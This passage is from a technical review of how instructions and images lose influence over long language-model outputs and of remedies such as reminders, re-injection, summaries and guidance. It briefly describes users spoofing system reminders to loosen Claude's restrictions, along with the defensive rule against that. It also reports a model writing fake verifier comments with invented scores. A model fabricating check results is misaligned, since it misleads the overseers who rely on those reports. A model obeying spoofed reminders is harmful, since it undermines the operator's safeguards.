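Tracking the risk of a first violation removes the effects of a constant error rate and of self-conditioning, but it introduces a selection problem. Outputs that are likely to fail do so early and drop out, so those left at token 5,000 are unusually reliable, and their low risk could hide a decline in the prompt's influence.

A stronger design compares different prompts on the same history. The experimenter keeps the first t tokens of a text the model wrote under an instruction and checks that they contain no violations. The model then gets the same new task three times, with the instruction in its original place, removed, or moved to just before the task. Each run uses the same sampler and continues until the model generates an end-of-text token.

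Suppose at t = 4,000 the replies follow the instruction 70% of the time with the original prompt in place, 60% with it removed, and 95% with the instruction moved next to the task. The remaining text then accounts for 60 points, the distant instruction adds only 10, and moving it closer adds another 25. Repeating the comparison at t = 100 shows whether that 25-point gap has grown with distance. Harder material or imitated errors can't explain the gaps, because all three versions share the same history and task.

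Li and colleagues carry out half of this design by returning to an earlier point and asking a standard question. This keeps the test equally hard at each round, but the histories still differ in length, in what the partner has said and in how many violations they contain. The 50-turn conversations with replaced constraints provide the other half, a recent instruction after a long history, but they have no matched run that tests an old instruction with the same text.

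The choice of instruction matters as much as the comparison. With "answer only in French", the version without the instruction might already comply in nearly every case, so the comparison couldn't measure what the prompt adds. Requiring a specific closing word, or a keyword in section 40, avoids this problem.

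## Images in long reasoning: a test case for fading and re-injection

Most of what an image contains never appears in the text a model writes about it. A model solving a geometry problem might write that a triangle has a right angle at B but never mention the number printed beside the longest side. If it needs that number 500 tokens later, it has to attend to the image again. With a written question, the model can easily restate the whole question in its reasoning.

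A vision-language model turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, and places them in the context with the text. The image then conditions the model's output like any other prompt. Researchers can delete it, hide it from particular tokens or insert it again without changing the text of the reasoning. They call the declining use of an image during long reasoning "visual forgetting", although the name implies an explanation that needs testing.

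### Taking the image away

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025), Sun, Sun and colleagues tested QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, on image-based mathematics questions from the MathVista benchmark. They discarded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the image. For the rest, they let the model reason normally, divided its output into eight equal parts, kept the first k parts, and had the model complete the reasoning without the image.

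Accuracy was 43.1% with the image available throughout and 40.9% when Sun and colleagues removed it halfway (k = 4). On the standard 1,000-question version of MathVista, that loss of 2.2 points is about 15 of the 691 remaining questions. Removing the image early could lower accuracy by about 20 points. They describe the loss as proportional to e^(−k), but this can only be a rough description, because a loss of 2.2 points at k = 4 would imply a loss of 44 points at k = 1, more than the model's entire accuracy.

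Sun and colleagues removed the image tokens and reset the key–value cache, where a model normally stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. The model then had to reprocess its own reasoning without the image, which erased the traces the image had left in the internal states of the text tokens. From the halfway point, the text alone was enough to reach almost the same accuracy.

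Attention to the image also declined. It was still clear one eighth of the way through the output, then fell, with fluctuations between layers. After about 20% of the output, the image had largely disappeared from the attention maps. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model. In a randomly chosen example, attention to the image became negligible within about 250 tokens.

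Dilution alone would not normally cause such a steep drop. Suppose an image takes up 256 tokens and the question 50. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the image's share would fall from 84% to 46% after 250 generated tokens. For the share to become negligible, the attention heads must also score the image's tokens lower than the recent text.

### Forgotten, or already written down?

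As with a text prompt, the small loss from removing the image halfway has two possible explanations. The model may have lost effective access to the image, or it may already have written down everything the question requires. Removing the image can't distinguish between the two, because it measures how much the model still gets from the image, not how much it is missing. Sun and colleagues favour the first explanation, forgetting, and warn that a model relying on its own text can invent visual details.

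Another possibility is that the model has already reached its answer by the halfway point of its reasoning. Tian and colleagues interrupted three 7-billion-parameter models at different points and asked for an immediate answer, with the image still in the context. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak. If QVQ behaves similarly, the second half of its reasoning often adds little even with the image, so removing the image for that half would lower accuracy only slightly.

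The late decline does suggest that longer reasoning can harm perception. When Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's wrong answers, it attributed 55% to perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% to faulty logic. Stopping the reasoning at 60% of its length corrected 8.8% of the wrong answers, and 15.4% were correct at at least one of four stopping points. But these shares include lucky guesses and leave out the correct answers that stopping early would have made wrong.

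Tian and colleagues ran a more direct test, using details that the reasoning has no need to mention. GPT-5 wrote true and false claims about each image without seeing the question, for example that thick grey clouds fill the sky. The researchers then cut the reasoning at various points, appended a claim and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether it was true. Although the image was still in the context, the model's accuracy fell as the cut came later, eventually approaching the 50% expected from guessing.

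The model may already have copied the relevant facts, but that can't explain this result, since most of the claims concern other facts. However, a model interrupted mid-calculation might do badly on any unrelated question. Asking it about details of a long written passage instead of an image would show how much of the decline comes from the interruption.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Many questions depend on a few visual facts that the model writes down early, so removing the image later does little harm. But the model also seems to get worse at reading new facts from the image, which matters when it missed or misread something the first time.

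### Showing the image again

If a model is missing something it could still learn from the image, supplying the image again should help. Sun and colleagues' method, Take-along Visual Conditioning, does this midway through the reasoning. The software clears the stored image tokens and averages each 4 × 4 block into one, which leaves a sixteenth as many. It then adds a bridging sentence, such as "Let me see the image again", and places the compressed image after the reasoning written so far. The model continues with the image close to the tokens it is about to write.

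Models don't normally receive an image in the middle of their own reasoning, so the method also has a training stage. QVQ wrote solutions to problems from public datasets, and another model checked the answers. When QVQ's first solution was wrong, which happened in 55.8% of cases, Sun and colleagues sampled eight more and kept the shortest correct one. They then inserted the bridging sentence, the image and a new description of it at the midpoint of each solution, and trained two versions of Qwen2-VL, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, to reproduce the edited solutions.

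The larger version averaged 43.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for QVQ. This difference also reflects the filtering of the training solutions, so it overstates what we can attribute to re-injection. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, is more informative. These are the smaller version's average scores on three benchmarks:

| Training and use | Average accuracy |
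|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% |
| Trained on the solutions, image shown once | 38.3% |
| Image repeated only when answering | 41.0% |
| Image repeated only in the training solutions | 41.4% |
| Image repeated in both | 43.2% |

Nearly half of the total gain came from ordinary training on the solutions. Repeating the image in the training solutions added 3.1 points even when the model was given the image only once while answering, so the training must have changed how the model used the first copy. Compressing the image made almost no difference; the average with the uncompressed image was 43.1%. The model therefore seems to need little fine detail from the second copy, or else some of the benefit comes from interrupting the reasoning.

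Tian and colleagues tested the interruption separately, on models not specially trained for it. They paused the reasoning at four roughly evenly spaced points and inserted either a lower-resolution copy of the image or a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both sharply increased attention to the image. Some of the increase from inserting the copy is automatic, because there are more image tokens to attend to, but the sentence adds no image tokens.

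A model called VLAA-Thinker averaged 51.7% on ten benchmarks normally, 52.3% with the sentences and 53.2% with the images. Vision-R1 averaged 50.4%, 51.0% and 51.7% on four benchmarks under the same three conditions. Replaying the image thus raised scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points, and a few words with no new visual information produced 40 to 50% of that gain.

These answers were also short. Vision-R1 wrote 291 tokens on average, so four replays meant repeating the image about every 60 tokens. The experiment shows that replay can help, but it doesn't show how often a model would need the image repeated over several thousand tokens.

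### Training a model to keep using the image

Replaying an image adds computation to every answer. The alternative is to train the model to use the original image better. Several such methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer and its format, so a model that guesses correctly without using the image gets full credit.

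Tian and colleagues added a bonus score for the true-or-false claims. They cut each practice answer at 20 random points and tested the model on a claim at each point. Later cuts counted for more, up to about 4.5 times as much as the earliest. The model received the bonus only if its final answer was correct, because it could otherwise have earned points by barely reasoning.

A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained this way averaged 55.9% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5% after GRPO without the claims. Using the claims added only half an hour to about 19 hours of training. The new model's answers were about as long as Vision-R1's. After this training, replaying the image no longer helped. The average on six benchmarks was 56.0% without replay and 55.8% with it, as one would expect if training and replay address the same weakness.

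In a smaller experiment, claims unrelated to the question raised the average from 49.0% to 52.5%, while closely related claims raised it only to 50.6%. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model could judge the related claims from its own reasoning, so those claims gave it less practice in using the image.

Directly rewarding attention to the image raised the average only from 51.6% to 51.8%, more evidence that attention weights are an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the image. *Remember-R1* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still had some success when it combined attention rewards with others. It rewards the model for mentioning visual keywords, especially late in the answer, for keeping its attention to the image from falling, and for attending to relevant regions. A separate vision-language model listed the keywords and regions, and people checked them.

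With all these rewards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 57.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 54.8% when the reward depended only on correct answers. Removing the reward for sustained attention, which was aimed most directly at fading, lowered the average the least, by 1.1 points. Removing the keyword reward lowered it by 1.7 points, and removing the region reward by 2.0. The keyword reward may work differently, since it encourages the model to put more of the picture's content into its text, which can then carry the information forward. The comparison with the correctness-only version also isn't entirely even, because only the full method learned from annotations.

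*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the image's direct influence instead, by hiding the image while keeping the reasoning text the same. On 500 problems, the KL divergence fell quickly at first, then dropped almost to zero when the model's answer was wrong but stayed higher when it was right. Attention to the image changed in much the same way in both cases. Chen and colleagues, however, found that attention declined less in correct answers, so the relationship between attention and correctness seems to depend on the model or on how one measures attention.

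Gong and colleagues turned this divergence into a training method. Their theoretical analysis suggests that changing a prediction helps most when the model has several plausible options and the text that follows still depends on the image. Computing this exactly would be impractical, so they select the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and call them reflection anchors. These are often words such as "examine" or "reconsider", where the reasoning can change direction. Training then updates the model only at the anchors, with a bonus for a large divergence over the next one to three tokens. The bonus is weighted by

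max(e^H − 2, 0),

where H is the entropy in nats and e^H is the effective number of options. A choice between two equally likely tokens gets no bonus, while a choice among five has a weight of 3.

They trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which writes about 2,000 tokens per answer, and tested it on six benchmarks. After 100 training steps, standard GRPO averaged 40.8% and the new method averaged 43.0%. Updating only the anchors, without the visual bonus, gave 41.5%, so the bonus added about 1.5 points. Training collapsed when the bonus was ten times the chosen strength, since a model can become more sensitive to an image without answering more questions correctly.

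A related model that writes about 6,000 tokens per answer gained 2.4 points over GRPO, compared with 2.2 for the original model. On the four benchmarks that require the most reasoning, it gained 3.6 points, compared with 2.7. This fits the idea that longer reasoning leaves more fading to correct, but the models are different, so length may not be the reason.

### Memory modules

Another approach adds a small number of trained vectors to the context during generation. In *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) keep the original model unchanged and give it one set of vectors for visual evidence and another for intermediate conclusions. At punctuation marks and line breaks, a small network called a router can add 4, 8 or 16 vectors from one of the sets. Before these vectors enter the context, an adapted copy of the model tailors them to the image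 and everything else in the context so far.

On four reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 53.8% with this module, compared with 47.5% after ordinary training on the same data. It also answered in 11.5 seconds instead of 14.0 because it wrote less. More memory didn't always help. Adding 8 vectors at every opportunity gave 52.7%, while adding 16 gave 52.0% and longer answers. When Ma and colleagues left the tailoring network untrained, the average was about 50%, so the number of added vectors can't explain the whole gain.

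It is less clear that the module works by restoring the image, because it also raised accuracy from 68.1% to 83.5% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that contain no images. The evidence for keeping two separate memories is weak. For a version with a single shared memory, Ma and colleagues report an average of 46.61% and a score of 22.37% on one benchmark, both identical to the unmodified model's results. Either the shared memory had no effect or someone copied the wrong figures.

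### Do the gains come from extra computation?

Any inserted tokens give a model more computation before it answers, and any interruption may prompt it to check its work. A fair test of re-injection has to rule out both as explanations for an improvement. The comparisons below come closest, although none rules out every alternative explanation.

| Method | Closest comparison | Average accuracy | Extra work per answer |
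|---|---|---|---|
| Image repeated in training and use, Sun and colleagues | Same solutions, image shown once | 38.3% → 43.2% | A compressed image and a sentence |
| Image replay, Tian and colleagues | A sentence telling the model to look | 52.3% → 53.2% | Four smaller images |
| Training with claims, Tian and colleagues | GRPO on the same data | 51.5% → 55.9% | None |
| Training with visual rewards, Chen and colleagues | GRPO with correctness only | 54.8% → 57.6% | None |
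| Training at anchors, Gong and colleagues | GRPO with 20% more steps | 41.5% → 43.0% | None |
| Memory module, Ma and colleagues | Ordinary training on the same data | 47.5% → 53.8% | Added vectors and a second network |

The rows use different models and benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. Even the same model's score can vary between papers. Sun and colleagues report 68.1% on MathVista for their smaller model, while Chen and colleagues list it at 62.1%. When Gong and colleagues compared methods built on the same version of Qwen2-VL, Sun and colleagues' model averaged 29.9% on six benchmarks and standard GRPO averaged 33.5%. The two models were trained on different data, but the result shows that repeating an image can matter less than how a model was trained.

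The training methods have the best controls. They add nothing to the context when the model answers, so extra computation at that stage can't explain their gains. Gong and colleagues also gave standard GRPO 20% more training steps to make up for the extra training computation their method uses, and it still scored 1.5 points lower than their method. But these experiments test whether a model can learn to use an image better, not whether showing the image again helps.

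The best available control for re-injection is the sentence that Tian and colleagues insert. It interrupts the model at nearly the same points but adds far fewer tokens than an image. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues report a run with a blank or unrelated image of the same size. An experiment could start each run from the same half-finished reasoning and insert the correct image, a blank one or an equal number of neutral text tokens. Any advantage of the correct image over the other two would then have to come from what it shows.

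## Repeating the context as text during generation

A written prompt is easier to repeat than an image, because software can insert it anywhere in the text. It is also easier for a model to copy, so repeating it can change the output in ways unrelated to how well the model follows it.

### What to repeat, when and in whose voice

Repeating the whole prompt preserves every detail, including one that matters only at the end, such as a required closing word. A summary uses fewer tokens but may leave that detail out. If software can identify which part of the prompt applies to the next passage, it can repeat only that part, such as the keyword for section 40 just before section 40.

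The simplest schedule is to repeat the context at a fixed interval, though a reminder may then interrupt a sentence. Waiting for a section boundary avoids this. A system could also repeat the context only when it detects drift, which saves tokens but requires a reliable detector and lets the text drift before the reminder arrives.

In a conversation, a reminder can arrive as a system message or as part of the user's next message. A single long output has no new messages partway through, so the software has to either stop the model and send a new request, or insert the reminder into the model's own text and remove it before anyone reads the result. If the reminder is inserted into the text, the model may treat it as something it wrote and continue in the reminder's style.

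The last choice is whether to keep the earlier output in the context. Keeping it preserves every detail, but also mistakes that the model may imitate. Rebuilding the context from the prompt and a summary removes the mistakes, along with anything the summary omits. The model must also process the rebuilt context from scratch, whereas adding a reminder at the end lets it reuse the stored results for the earlier text.

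### What an interval buys

Suppose attention is spread evenly over all tokens, and software inserts a P-token prompt again after every k generated tokens. After t generated tokens the context contains m = 1 + ⌊t/k⌋ copies, and together they receive

mP / (mP + t)

of the attention. With a 200-token prompt and an interval of 1,000 tokens, there are nine copies at t = 8,000, just after the latest insertion. They make up 1,800 of 9,800 tokens, or 18%, compared with 2.4% for a single copy. The price is 1,600 extra tokens, a fifth of the output's length.

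Without repetition, the prompt's share of attention falls towards zero as the output grows. Repeating a prompt of P tokens after every k tokens of output keeps the share from dropping below P/(P + k), which is 17% here. Keeping it at 50% or more would take a copy every 200 tokens, so the reminders would be as long as the output. Raising the attention scores of a single copy by ln 9, or about 2.2, gives it the same share as nine copies without adding text.

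Repeating a long prompt raises its share of the context less per added token than repeating a short one. Without repetition, a 2,000-token system prompt makes up 20% of the context after 8,000 tokens of output. Repeating it every 1,000 tokens raises this to 69% but adds 16,000 tokens, twice the length of the output.

Rebuilding the context leaves less text to store. If the software cuts the context down to the 200-token prompt and a 300-token summary after every 1,000 tokens of output, the prompt makes up 40% of the context at the start of each stretch and 13% at the end, however long the output becomes.

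Recency may matter more than any of these shares. If attention were uniform, moving the only copy of the prompt from the beginning to the end would change nothing, because it would still be 200 tokens out of 8,200. But in the 50-turn conversations of Canaverde and colleagues, a constraint stated at turn 41 worked about as well as one stated at turn 1, despite forty turns of competing text. A 20-token reminder every 1,000 tokens raises the instruction's share at t = 8,000 only from 2.4% to 4.3%, but it keeps some version of the instruction within 1,000 tokens. If recency matters as much as those conversations suggest, the short reminder could provide much of the benefit for a tenth of the tokens.

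### Goal reminders in conversations

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested such reminders and modelled their effect mathematically. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence Dₜ between the next-token predictions of a test model and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for behaviour consistent with the original goal. Dₜ compares two models rather than measuring the prompt's influence directly. The models can disagree even if neither has drifted, so only a change in Dₜ over the conversation could indicate drift.

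Their model of the change is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is a systematic tendency, ηₜ is bounded noise and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If g pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. In the simplest case, g(D) = −c(D − m), with c between 0 and 1, and the divergence settles around m. A reminder of strength δ at every turn lowers this level by δ/c. The effect of a single reminder shrinks by a factor of 1 − c each turn, so an occasional reminder gives only temporary relief.

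Dongre and colleagues also give a bound on the distance from the equilibrium D*:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. They interpret δ̄ > ε as the case in which reminders lower the equilibrium. But the right-hand side then eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for an upper bound on a distance. They describe the bound as illustrative, and the evidence for levelling off has to come from the experiments.

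In the first experiment, models rewrote a passage eight times. Each version had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, but successive messages made conflicting requests, such as for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Reminders of the original rules came at turns 3 and 6. The divergence fluctuated but did not rise steadily, averaging about 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B version. In an example with a slightly different word limit and a reminder at turn 4, the 8B model exceeded the limit at turns 2 and 3 and complied again after the reminder. The task doesn't cleanly measure forgetting, though, because a model that adds an anecdote may be obeying the latest message.

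To test for an equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, and interpreted a negative slope b as a force that restores the divergence to its usual level. However, pure noise also produces a negative slope. If every Dₜ were an independent random value around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one. The slope would be −1, and the line would explain half the variance. The fits without reminders nearly match this, with slopes of −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 49% of the variance explained for both.

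The fits also give mixed evidence on reminders. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The 8B model's slope with reminders was −2.44. In the fitted equation, this makes any deviation from the equilibrium change sign and grow by 44% each turn, so the divergence wouldn't settle at 17.6. Eight turns provide only seven changes to fit, which may explain these odd values.

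The second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in online retail and air travel. The test models played the customers, each with a fixed goal and personality, and received a restatement of the goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model, o1, scored how well each message fitted the customer's goal and character on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages over all turns, without and with reminders:

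| Model playing the customer | Divergence from GPT-4.1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and the judge's scores rose by 16 to 27%. The models' messages stayed about as similar in meaning to GPT-4.1's, though the similarity fell slightly for the two smaller models. The judge may partly have rewarded customers for repeating a goal they had just read. Another table in the paper shows divergence falling by 16 to 42%. Its values are all below 0.6 and it lists a different Qwen model, so the two sets of results can't be combined.

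Reminders improved the customers' behaviour in τ-bench even though, without them, the divergence stayed within a narrow range from early to late turns. They may therefore help by making the goal clearer or more prominent, and not only by restoring something that had faded. Dongre and colleagues do not report testing an unrelated message at the same turns. This control matters because in Tian and colleagues' image experiments, an inserted sentence alone produced much of the gain from replaying the image.

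### Running summaries and restated passages

Systems for writing long stories began re-supplying context before models' context windows could hold a whole novel. Two early methods, Re3 and DOC, had a model write an outline, then prompted it repeatedly to write the story from that outline. *RECURRENTGPT* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead develops the outline during writing. At each step, ChatGPT writes a paragraph of 200 to 400 words, a plan for the next one and an updated summary of 10 to 20 sentences. The next prompt contains the latest paragraph, the plan, the summary and a few earlier passages retrieved for their relevance to the plan.

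Human readers compared pairs of stories of about 3,000 or 6,000 words and preferred RecurrentGPT for coherence in 82 to 87% of comparisons with a version of ChatGPT that simply kept writing. That version also lost its earlier text once the context window was full, so the result is better evidence about truncation than about fading. Readers preferred RecurrentGPT to Re3 and DOC less often, in 57 to 69% of comparisons for coherence in the 6,000-word stories. Removing the summary or the search mainly harmed coherence. In science fiction, for example, readers preferred the full system to one without the summary by 65% to 31%.

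A running summary can also lose the original instruction. RecurrentGPT prompts the model to delete information it no longer needs from the summary, and an instruction about the last word of a novel may seem unnecessary for most of the book. If each update had a 98% chance of keeping the instruction, the instruction would have a 67% chance of surviving 20 updates. Copying fixed instructions word for word into every prompt and summarising only the story would avoid this risk.

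Newer models can keep a long source in the context and repeat only selected parts of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation*, built a system called RAL-Writer for summarising three scientific papers in 4,000 to 16,000 words. It first plans the summary, then writes it one step at a time. At each step, the model receives all three papers, the text so far and the requirements for the next part. The system also splits the papers into chunks of up to 512 tokens and adds copies of the most important ones at the end of the prompt. Its score for a chunk at relative position x in the input, with x running from 0 to 1, is

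I = R − b·|2x − 1|ᵃ.

R measures how closely the chunk matches the current writing step. The second term lowers the scores of chunks near the beginning and end of the input, where models already tend to use information.

Zhang and colleagues compared RAL-Writer with AgentWrite, which plans and writes in the same way but doesn't repeat any passages. They measured consistency with the papers by having GPT-4o-mini answer questions using only the finished summary, then grade those answers against reference answers. RAL-Writer raised the average score from 54.1 to 55.3 out of 100 with Qwen2.5-14B and from 52.4 to 54.2 with the 32B version. Writing quality, also scored by a language model, rose by 1.2 and 1.6 points. The length score fell from 79 to 75 for the smaller model but rose from 61 to 77 for the larger one.

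Planning and writing in steps helped far more than repeating passages. Qwen2.5-14B's consistency score was 40.1 when it wrote the whole summary in one response, compared with 54.1 with AgentWrite, which plans and writes in steps. Much of that difference probably comes from length, since the single responses averaged about 2,000 words and left out more. Compressing the source papers to half their length before writing lowered AgentWrite's score from 54.1 to 44.5.

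The benefit of repetition also disappeared in the longest task. At a target of 16,000 words, RAL-Writer's consistency score was 0.7 points lower than AgentWrite's with the smaller model and nearly the same with the larger one. If repetition mainly counteracted fading over a long output, its benefit should have grown with length. But the test has little bearing on fading within a single response, because neither system came close to 16,000 words and both prompt the model afresh at every step.

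The correction for a chunk's position probably contributed little. With the best settings, a = 60 and b = 0.3, the penalty is 0.09 for a chunk 1% of the way into the input but only 0.0005 for one 5% of the way in, so nearly all chunks are ranked by relevance alone. The number of chunks copied mattered more. Consistency was highest with 12, or up to about 6,000 extra tokens per step, and dropped sharply with 16. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant material and to prompts that approached or exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens.

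### Interrupting a story every few hundred tokens

Repeating a prompt word for word within a single output can do harm. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, gave base models a one-sentence story opening, blocked the token that ends the text and made them write 4,500 tokens. At fixed intervals, software inserted a sentence as if the model had written it. The inserted sentence was the opening itself, a sentence that led back to the opening, or a change of subject such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". A penalty on recently used tokens reduced repetition in all the versions below.

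In a companion study, Ono Filho (2026), in *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It*, used the same openings and discarded the earlier text at each interruption, sometimes replacing it with a recap written by the model. Claude Opus 5 read the complete stories with the inserted text removed and scored them from 0 to 10. Integration means that the story takes up earlier characters and ideas again and connects them, and development means that it builds on what came before instead of restarting. Each row is an average over ten stories by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base:

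| Intervention | Integration | Development | Coherence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Opening repeated every 150 tokens | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| New subject every 150 tokens | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| New subject every 300 tokens | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New subject every 900 tokens | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Return to the opening every 900 tokens | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
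| Context rebuilt from the opening every 300 tokens, paragraph break | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Context rebuilt from the opening every 300 tokens, new subject | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Context rebuilt from the opening and a recap every 300 tokens, new subject | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

In the companion study, the fourth row's label, "verbatim context", means that the earlier text stays in the context unchanged while the software inserts a new subject. It does not mean that the prompt is repeated, so the row's low scores are not evidence against repeating a prompt.

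The second row does test repetition, which scored below uninterrupted writing on all four measures. But changing the subject every 150 tokens scored about as badly, so most of the harm to the story as a whole seems to come from interrupting so often. At an interval of 900 tokens, a sentence leading back to the opening scored slightly higher than no interruption on three measures. A change of subject did almost as well, so there is little sign that returning to the opening caused the improvement.

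Copying explains much of the damage from repeating the opening. Ono Filho also had the judge score 96-token passages separately. With the opening repeated, 60% of these passages consisted mostly of text already in the story, compared with 27% in uninterrupted stories. The copied passages averaged 0.7 for surprise, while the others averaged 2.2, slightly more than the 1.8 for new passages in uninterrupted stories.

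Any fixed wording can become a cue for copying. The interruptions that changed the subject used the same four sentences in rotation, and the model tended to follow each sentence with what it had written the last time that sentence appeared. When the interruptions came every 150 or 300 tokens, 65 to 80% of the passages after them were mostly copies. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens and sometimes mistook a passage copied from further back for a surprising turn. Rebuilding the context eliminated the copying, and Ono Filho suggests a new sentence each time as another solution. A reworded reminder of an instruction would have to keep its exact meaning.

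Rebuilding the context also re-injects the opening, with little text after it. When only a paragraph break followed the opening, the stories scored lower than uninterrupted ones, so having the prompt close by wasn't enough to improve them. Adding a new subject raised every score. Adding the recap as well raised integration by another 0.7 points, but on the combined measure chosen in advance, the recap's advantage over rebuilding without one could have been chance (p = 0.13). Even the best version's scores were all below 3 out of 10, and the judge may have mistaken a series of fresh stories that return to the same opening for a unified text.

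Human readers noticed a loss of coherence that the judge's scores didn't show. Three people rated nine short passages from each of seven versions of the experiment. They gave uninterrupted writing with the repetition penalty 7.7 out of 10 for coherence, and passages from the regularly interrupted versions 5.7 to 6.3. Some passages contained the inserted sentence, so the ratings include the break in flow that a reader would see if the software didn't remove that sentence.

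Using a monitor to decide when to intervene brought no clear benefit over a fixed schedule. The monitor, which tracked the model's uncertainty and shifts in meaning, inserted the return sentences about as often as a schedule of once every 900 tokens, and the passages that followed scored almost the same. However, it checked for changes in the story, not for violations of an instruction, which are often easier to detect.

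Inserted text can also lead the model to imitate the source of the reminder. In the companion study, a model wrote Python functions for packing items into as few bins as possible. A program tested each function and inserted the result as a comment beginning with "# Verifier:". Each 4,500-token notebook contained about three real results, and the model added an average of 16.4 fake ones with invented scores. A version that also received a scoreboard and a question every 300 tokens wrote fewer fake results (6.2), but also fewer functions than any other version. Ono Filho recommends sending such messages through a separate channel or marking them with tokens that the model cannot generate.

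These experiments measured how interesting and connected a text is, not whether it follows an instruction. Nearly all of them used base models, which haven't learned to distinguish an instruction from the rest of a document. A chat model might treat a reminder as a command and be less likely to copy the text that followed it the first time.

### Reminders in assistants and coding agents

Developers already repeat instructions mid-conversation in their products. The April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, describes a "long_conversation_reminder" intended to help Claude remember its instructions. Anthropic's software adds the reminder to the end of the user's message, so it comes just before the model's reply. Other reminders, such as one about cybersecurity, may appear when a classifier flags a message.

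Placing reminders in the user's message creates a security problem, because users can type text that looks like a reminder from Anthropic. Anthropic therefore tells Claude in the system prompt to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message if the text encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values. Anthropic also states there that it never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions.

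Reminders can also be out of date. If a user asks for formal prose at the start of a conversation and a relaxed tone an hour later, an automatic reminder of the first request would undo the second. The reminders in Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task were designed to have this effect. Claude's system prompt addresses part of this problem with an instruction to follow the long-conversation reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. But the model has to judge relevance, and if it judges wrongly, it could ignore an instruction that still applies.

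Coding agents rebuild their context when a session grows too long. In Claude Code, the /compact command replaces the conversation with a structured summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, most of the material loaded at the start of the session then reloads automatically, including files in which users write their preferences and project rules. These instructions therefore return in their original wording rather than as part of the summary. Claude Code also re-reads up to five files right after compaction, so it works from their current contents rather than an old copy in the conversation.

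Anthropic lists only one part of the startup material that doesn't return after compaction, the short descriptions of "skills" (sets of instructions that the agent can load for particular tasks). Only the skills that the agent has already used remain. This saves a few hundred tokens, but the agent may no longer have the description of a skill that first becomes useful late in a session.

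## Strengthening the prompt without adding text

Repeating a prompt makes the context longer and gives the model more text to copy. Developers who run the model themselves can avoid both problems by giving the original prompt more weight at every token, either in the final probabilities or in the attention weights. A related technique bypasses the prompt and changes the model's residual stream. Developers who can only send text to a hosted chatbot can't use any of these methods.

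### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. At each step the model makes two predictions, one with the prompt x and one without it, and the software extrapolates from the second through the first:

log p̂(w) = log p(w | h) + γ [log p(w | x, h) − log p(w | h)] + constant.

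Here h is the text so far, γ is the guidance strength, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of a French opening from 1% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 42. At γ = 2, guidance applies that factor twice, raising the probability to 95%.

Guidance amplifies only the prompt's direct influence, which is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Where the two predictions agree, γ makes no difference. The prompt's influence through the text already written is present in both predictions, so it cancels out. If the log ratio between them has shrunk to a quarter of its early size, restoring it takes γ = 4, which also exaggerates every other difference between the two predictions.

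A small remaining influence can be worth amplifying. In the earlier invented example, the instruction cut the risk of an English token from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. At γ = 2, the risk falls to one in a hundred thousand, and the chance of 2,000 tokens without any English rises from 82% to 98%.

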